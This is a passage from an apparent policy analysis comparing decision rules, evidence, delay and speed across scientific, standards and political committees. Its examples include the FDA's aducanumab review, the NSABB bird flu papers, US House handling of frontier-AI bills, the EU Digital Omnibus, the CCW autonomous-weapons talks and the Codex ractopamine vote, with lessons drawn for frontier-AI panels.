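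A 2020 case shows how much a committee's review depends on the question it is asked. One trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, had apparently succeeded, and another had failed. The FDA asked its advisers whether they could treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through an accelerated procedure based on the drug's effect on a protein in the brain. It hadn't asked the committee about that procedure, and three advisers resigned.

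The public vote didn't change the decision, but it showed clearly that the FDA had gone against the advice. This would have been much easier to miss if the meeting had been closed and followed by a short summary.

In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed medical devices that use generative AI, and in November 2025 it discussed such devices for mental health. The committee did not vote on a product at either meeting. At the second, the FDA described a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with depression. It then asked how the risks and the evidence needed would change if the example were different, for instance if the chatbot were available without a prescription.

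This is a sensible way to use experts before anyone knows which test should be decisive. The committee could advise on what trials should measure, and the FDA could use that advice once it had a real product to review. Companies also get earlier notice of what the agency will ask for.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

In August 2011, two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might become able to spread between mammals. The US government had helped fund the work and asked the NSABB, a board of outside experts, whether publishing it could help someone cause a pandemic.

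On 20 December the government announced the board's unanimous advice that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Neither the journals nor the authors had to comply. Officials meant to give the missing details to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but they had no system for doing this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
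| 20 December 2011 | The government announces the advice to withhold details |
| 20 January 2012 | 39 flu researchers announce a voluntary 60-day pause in such work |
| 16–17 February 2012 | Experts convened by the World Health Organization favour full publication after a delay |
| 29–30 March 2012 | The NSABB reviews revised manuscripts and reverses its advice |
| May and June 2012 | The journals publish both papers in full |
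| 23 January 2013 | The researchers end their pause |
| 17 October 2014 | The US government pauses funding for certain studies of flu and two other respiratory viruses |
| 19 December 2017 | The government lifts the funding pause |

The board gave several reasons for changing its mind in March. The revised papers explained the results and their risks more clearly, and members had heard new evidence that the findings could help countries monitor the virus. In December the board had preferred to publish some of the information and share the rest only with a limited group, but this had proved impractical, partly because of export control law. Members therefore had to choose between full publication and none.

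The experts voted unanimously to publish the American team's paper, and by 12 to 6 to publish the Dutch team's. An ISO draft with a third of the votes against it would have failed. From the vote counts, the government could see that the experts were much less comfortable with the Dutch paper, which a single statement of consensus would have hidden.

Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. His letter alone doesn't prove that, but the board depended on the government for its questions and much of its information, and the government had also helped fund the research.

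Both pauses lasted longer than people might have expected. The researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year. The funding pause, which followed safety lapses at federal laboratories, was open-ended and was to last until the government had a new policy for reviewing such research. The NSABB delivered its recommendations in May 2016, but the government took another 19 months to adopt a policy and lift the pause. A body that recommends a pause should therefore find out who will write the conditions for ending it and how long that will take.

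### What would carry over to frontier AI

The FDA's practice of publishing the question, the vote and the reasons would work for almost any AI panel. It takes little time and doesn't require members to agree. The EU's Scientific Panel, which has not said whether it voted in October 2026, could do the same and remove confidential details from the reasons. Members should also be able to add a question of their own, since the aducanumab committee was never asked about the procedure the FDA later used to approve the drug.

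Regular reports with short updates between them would also work for AI. A cut-off date is acceptable if the next report is a few months away. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* also concludes that AI needs faster reporting cycles than traditional panels have developed. However, Oweke notes that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, so a panel should return to each brief in the next full report and correct anything that turned out to be wrong.

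Line-by-line approval works only when the evidence changes slowly. By the time 195 governments had agreed on a sentence about what the best models can do, those models could be out of use. Governments could instead promise to respond to an AI panel's report in writing by a fixed date. They would have to take a position on the findings, as they do at the IPCC, but couldn't delay publication. A government that refuses to take part, as the United States might, could still decline to respond.

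The IPCC's graded terms for likelihood would only partly suit reviews of new AI capabilities. A probability of 90% is meaningful when it rests on many studies that other scientists have checked. A new capability may have been tested by only one evaluator, in ten attempts, and that evaluator's confidence interval shows the uncertainty more accurately than a word such as "likely".

The IPCC's review also relies on open literature, which lets a reviewer who doubts a claim look up the paper. Much of the evidence about frontier models is in company files, so the NSABB is a better precedent. Its members read unpublished manuscripts in confidence before they voted. Most members of the EU's Scientific Panel usually can't read what a company hands over. Giving every voting member access would increase the risk of a leak, but the NSABB managed with 18 voters, and the Panel could give access to a group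 of similar size.

An FDA committee can vote on whether a drug works because a trial has measured an outcome agreed on in advance, and the company can't sell the drug without providing the data. Frontier AI mostly lacks both conditions. If a panel voted today on whether a model was "safe", its members would probably be answering different questions. They could more usefully vote on a narrow claim, such as whether a model can break into a given kind of network without help, or discuss invented cases, as the Digital Health Advisory Committee did.

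The NSABB saw the bird flu papers only after the researchers had finished the experiments, when it could influence little except publication. On the first day of its March meeting, the US government announced a policy that moved part of the review earlier by requiring agencies to check the projects they funded for seven kinds of experiment with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. A list like that is harder to write for AI, because developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. But developers could agree before training which results would make them stop and call in outside experts, and who would be allowed to see the details.

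## How political committees handle comparable questions

An expert on an FDA committee should judge a drug by the evidence, regardless of who benefits. Legislators and diplomats represent voters or states, so they can openly consider who benefits. A member of the US Congress may oppose an AI rule because it would eliminate jobs at home, and doesn't have to give the technical reasons that ISO requires for a no vote.

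Political committees can also trade support across unrelated subjects. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws put it into a large budget bill, so that senators who wanted the budget would have to accept the moratorium too. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By November 2026 members of both parties were trying to attach limits on AI chip exports to the next defence bill, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it is a good place to attach proposals that might never get a vote of their own.

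People who prefer the current law also often need only to delay a bill to win. If it hasn't passed when the two-year Congress ends, it lapses and its supporters have to start again.

### How a bill waits in the House of Representatives

1. A member introduces a bill, and the Speaker, who presides over the House, refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. If several committees share the subject, the Speaker names a main one and can set time limits for the others.
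2. The chair of the main committee decides whether to hold a hearing and a vote. The House's rules don't oblige the chair to do either.
3. If the committee approves the bill, it usually sends the House a written report.
4. The majority party's leaders decide whether and when the full House votes.
5. If a committee has held a bill for 30 legislative days (days on which the House meets), members can sign a discharge petition. With 218 signatures, a majority of the 435 seats, they can bring the bill to the floor without the committee's approval.

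Few bills get past the second step. The House numbers its bills and committee reports in order. By the summer of 2026 it had reached bill 9,641 and report 749, or about one report for every 13 bills, according to a page of the Congressional Record on GovInfo, the government's document site. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many bills leave committee, because some reports concern procedure and the House can take up a bill without a report.

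A committee can move quickly if its chair wants to. H.R. 7266, which went to the energy subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had a drafting session eight days after its introduction in January 2026. The full committee reported it 93 days after introduction, according to the action history in LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB7266* (2026).

The same committee received the main federal bill on frontier AI that July. The bill came from a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had released on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years. It would also have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and barred states from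 regulating how companies build models.

As a single bill, the draft could have gone to as many as eight committees, and any of them might have held it up. Its drafters therefore split it into smaller bills, 11 of which had cleared committee by September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

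Splitting the draft let the less disputed parts, such as research funding, move ahead of the safety rules. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The Speaker referred it to Energy and Commerce, and also to the Science Committee for a period he would set later. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further steps as of 9 September.

A discharge petition for the FRONTIER Act would have had difficulty getting enough signatures. In September, 107 Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Even if all of them had signed, the petition would have needed 111 more signatures, including some from Republicans willing to defy their leaders.

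The Democrats won the House in November's elections. Trahan began rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and would add audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement. She can probably get a stronger text through the House after January than she could have in December. A legislator can wait for an opponent to give in, as in the attrition model, or for voters to replace that opponent. The president is still a Republican, so a stronger House bill may not become law.

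Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, which could bring the subject together in one place. Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

### Eight months for the Omnibus

Politicians can also act much faster than a standards committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill on energy permits and data-centre costs that senators introduced in September 2026. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November, and the president signed it on 3 December. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026), the bill's supporters had been working on permitting reform throughout that Congress. Most of the bargaining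 may therefore have happened before senators introduced the bill.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, took 250 days from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, about halfway through that period. Its negotiators reached a provisional agreement with the Council six weeks later. On 16 June, Parliament approved the agreement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026).

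The deadline was probably the main reason for this speed. Without a new law, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026. Supporters of the postponement had to agree on a text before then, while opponents could have blocked it by dragging out the talks. Nothing comparable happens automatically when JTC 21 misses a date.

Majority voting kept opponents from stalling the text. Parliament needed only more votes for it than against it. The Council needs 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, which is nearly the same as CEN's rule for voting on standards. Yet EN 18286 took far longer than the text, so the voting rule alone can't explain the difference. CEN's experts must also reach consensus before the vote, whereas a political group in Parliament knows from the start that the others may outvote it.

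Parliament's procedure also left little room for late changes. According to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), the chairs of two committees presented the agreed text as a single amendment. Two political groups tabled 14 more amendments, but members would vote on those only if they first passed a motion to reopen the agreement, and they adopted none of them.

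The 174 abstentions were more than a quarter of the votes. If all those members had voted no, the law would still have passed Parliament by 423 to 231. At ISO, a draft with 35% of the votes against it would fail.

The narrow text also helped, since lawmakers were changing an existing law rather than writing a new one. The Official Journal of the European Union describes the changes as "targeted amendments". But Parliament and the Council added subjects the Commission hadn't proposed, including a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban may have made the package easier for members who disliked the postponement to accept. A standards committee couldn't make such a trade, because the Commission's request fixes what each standard has to cover.

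### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Since 2013 governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. Unlike at ISO, one state can therefore block a decision (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

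Because of this, the states have mostly agreed on mandates, which are instructions for what to discuss next. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers the early mandates.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016 |
| 2016 | Set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts |
| 2021 | No progress towards binding rules at the five-yearly review conference |
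| 2023 | The group is to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding |
| November 2026 | The group has two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding |

The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that blocked binding rules that year. The 2023 mandate, repeated in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), avoided the dispute by leaving the legal question open. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that the experts would only continue gathering ideas. It also pointed out that they would meet for just ten days a year. That schedule allowed about 30 days of meetings over three years.

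The experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Support for moving to negotiations was also growing. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted more than 40 states in favour at the start of one week in March 2026 and more than 70 by the end of it. In a committee of the UN General Assembly, where states vote by majority, 163 states backed a resolution in October that called for negotiations.

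None of this let supporters bypass their opponents at the review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Delegates agreed on the new mandate after four in the morning on 21 November, but they never got to the planned review of how states were applying the existing convention.

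*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate is some progress, because the experts will now work on an instrument rather than its elements and have to address its legal status. But a state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028, fifteen years after the talks began.

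The 2028 deadline also lacks the force of the one behind the Omnibus, because no new rule takes effect if the talks fail. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, but there are no specific bans. A state that is developing such weapons therefore has little reason to make concessions, since it loses little by waiting and may gain time to build them.

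Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this in 1997, when they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The ban was clear and came quickly, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The best argument for accepting the CCW's consensus rule is that a treaty would matter most if the countries that build autonomous weapons signed it, though they may never do so, however long the others wait.

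### Ractopamine and the two-vote majority

Two UN agencies created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write food standards. Independent experts assess whether a substance is safe, and member governments then decide whether to adopt a limit. Codex standards are voluntary, but they matter in trade disputes because national measures based on them are presumed acceptable under World Trade Organization rules. A country with a stricter rule may have to justify it.

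Members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission normally adopt dozens of standards a year by consensus, but they couldn't agree on limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) lists favourable expert assessments from 2004, 2006 and 2010. By 2010 the proposed limits had reached Step 8, the last step before adoption, where they stayed. In July 2011 the members voted 68 to 59 against settling the question by secret vote.

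In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote on adopting the limits, and the EU, which opposed them, asked for any vote to be secret. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records the three ballots that followed:

- 92 to 41 to vote in secret
- 68 to 64 to hold a vote on the limits at all
- 69 to 67 to adopt them

WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* confirms the last count and adds that seven members abstained. If one country had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied. The new standard allows 10 micrograms of the drug per kilogram of muscle and more in liver and kidney.

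In a report, the American delegate attributed the opposition mainly to consumer concerns and described most of the scientific questions as settled. The EU also disputed the science, citing a 2009 opinion in which its own food safety authority found the evidence of safety uncertain. Its governments raised ethical objections about animal welfare as well. Unlike the IPCC's authors, the Codex experts didn't have to negotiate their wording with governments, so readers could tell what the scientists had concluded and, separately, that almost half the governments did not want to act on it.

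### Whether voting cured the deadlock

The vote ended the deadlock over the text, but the dispute continued. The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations, and the EU kept its ban on meat from animals treated with ractopamine. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft statement for EU farm ministers, asked the Commission to strengthen its checks on exporting countries. In a statement after the vote, reproduced in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the EU argued that universal standards need universal acceptance.

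The limits still helped exporters by making it easier for countries such as the United States to challenge foreign bans, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. About six weeks after the vote, Taiwan gave notice of plans to allow small amounts of ractopamine in imported beef. The timing doesn't show that the vote caused this, but governments that wanted to lift a ban could now cite an international standard.

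Voting did not become the usual way to settle disputes. Limits for rBST, a hormone that raises milk production in cows, had been at Step 8 since 1995. At the same 2012 session, the members sent the limits back to scientific experts for an updated review, though the United States considered the existing science sufficient. Even after winning the ractopamine vote, the United States said that adoption by vote should be a rare exception.

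The EU's draft statement suggested three ways to avoid another such vote. The first was to drop work early when members clearly won't agree. That would save effort, but it would also let a country stop a standard by announcing its opposition before anyone had studied the science. The EU had tried something similar with zilpaterol, another growth drug, arguing that a safety assessment would waste time because the EU would block consensus anyway. The members still asked for the assessment, after a UN lawyer pointed out that Codex had always assessed substances that met its criteria.

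The second idea was to suspend a finished text until members reach consensus, which would make the long wait at Step 8 official. The third, which only some governments supported, was to require a large majority and more transparency. Under a two-thirds rule like ISO's, the ractopamine standard would have failed, since it would have needed 91 of the 136 votes for or against, 22 more than it got. But a standard that did pass would have had much wider support. Transparency would also have helped, because the secret ballot, which the EU had requested, let governments vote without explaining themselves at home.

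An international test for dangerous AI capabilities could have the same problem. If governments adopted it by a margin of two votes, those that voted against it could keep using their own tests, and a developer would have to satisfy both those and the international one. A narrow vote is more useful when the outvoted governments have to comply, as they do with EU law.

### Standards, scientific and political committees compared

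| | Standards committees | Scientific committees | Political committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Consensus on the draft, then a vote that needs a large majority | Varies: a vote at the FDA, the chair and writers for the International AI Safety Report, every government at the IPCC | Majority in the European Parliament; every state at the CCW; Codex prefers consensus but can vote |
| Evidence | Members' technical knowledge and comments on drafts | Published research, trial data and sometimes confidential papers | Expert advice, lobbying and public opinion, none of it binding |
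| Use of delay | A side holds out for its own text | Members wait for better data; at the IPCC, governments also fight over dates | Opponents keep a bill off the agenda or refuse consensus |
| Accountability | To national bodies and often employers, whose names the public may not know | To the body that appoints them, and to other scientists if they publish their reasons | To voters or governments; weaker when the vote is secret |
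| Speed | About 3.4 years for EN 18286, from request to citation | From a day or two for an FDA meeting to 5–7 years for an IPCC cycle | About 8 months for the Omnibus; at least 15 years for autonomous weapons |
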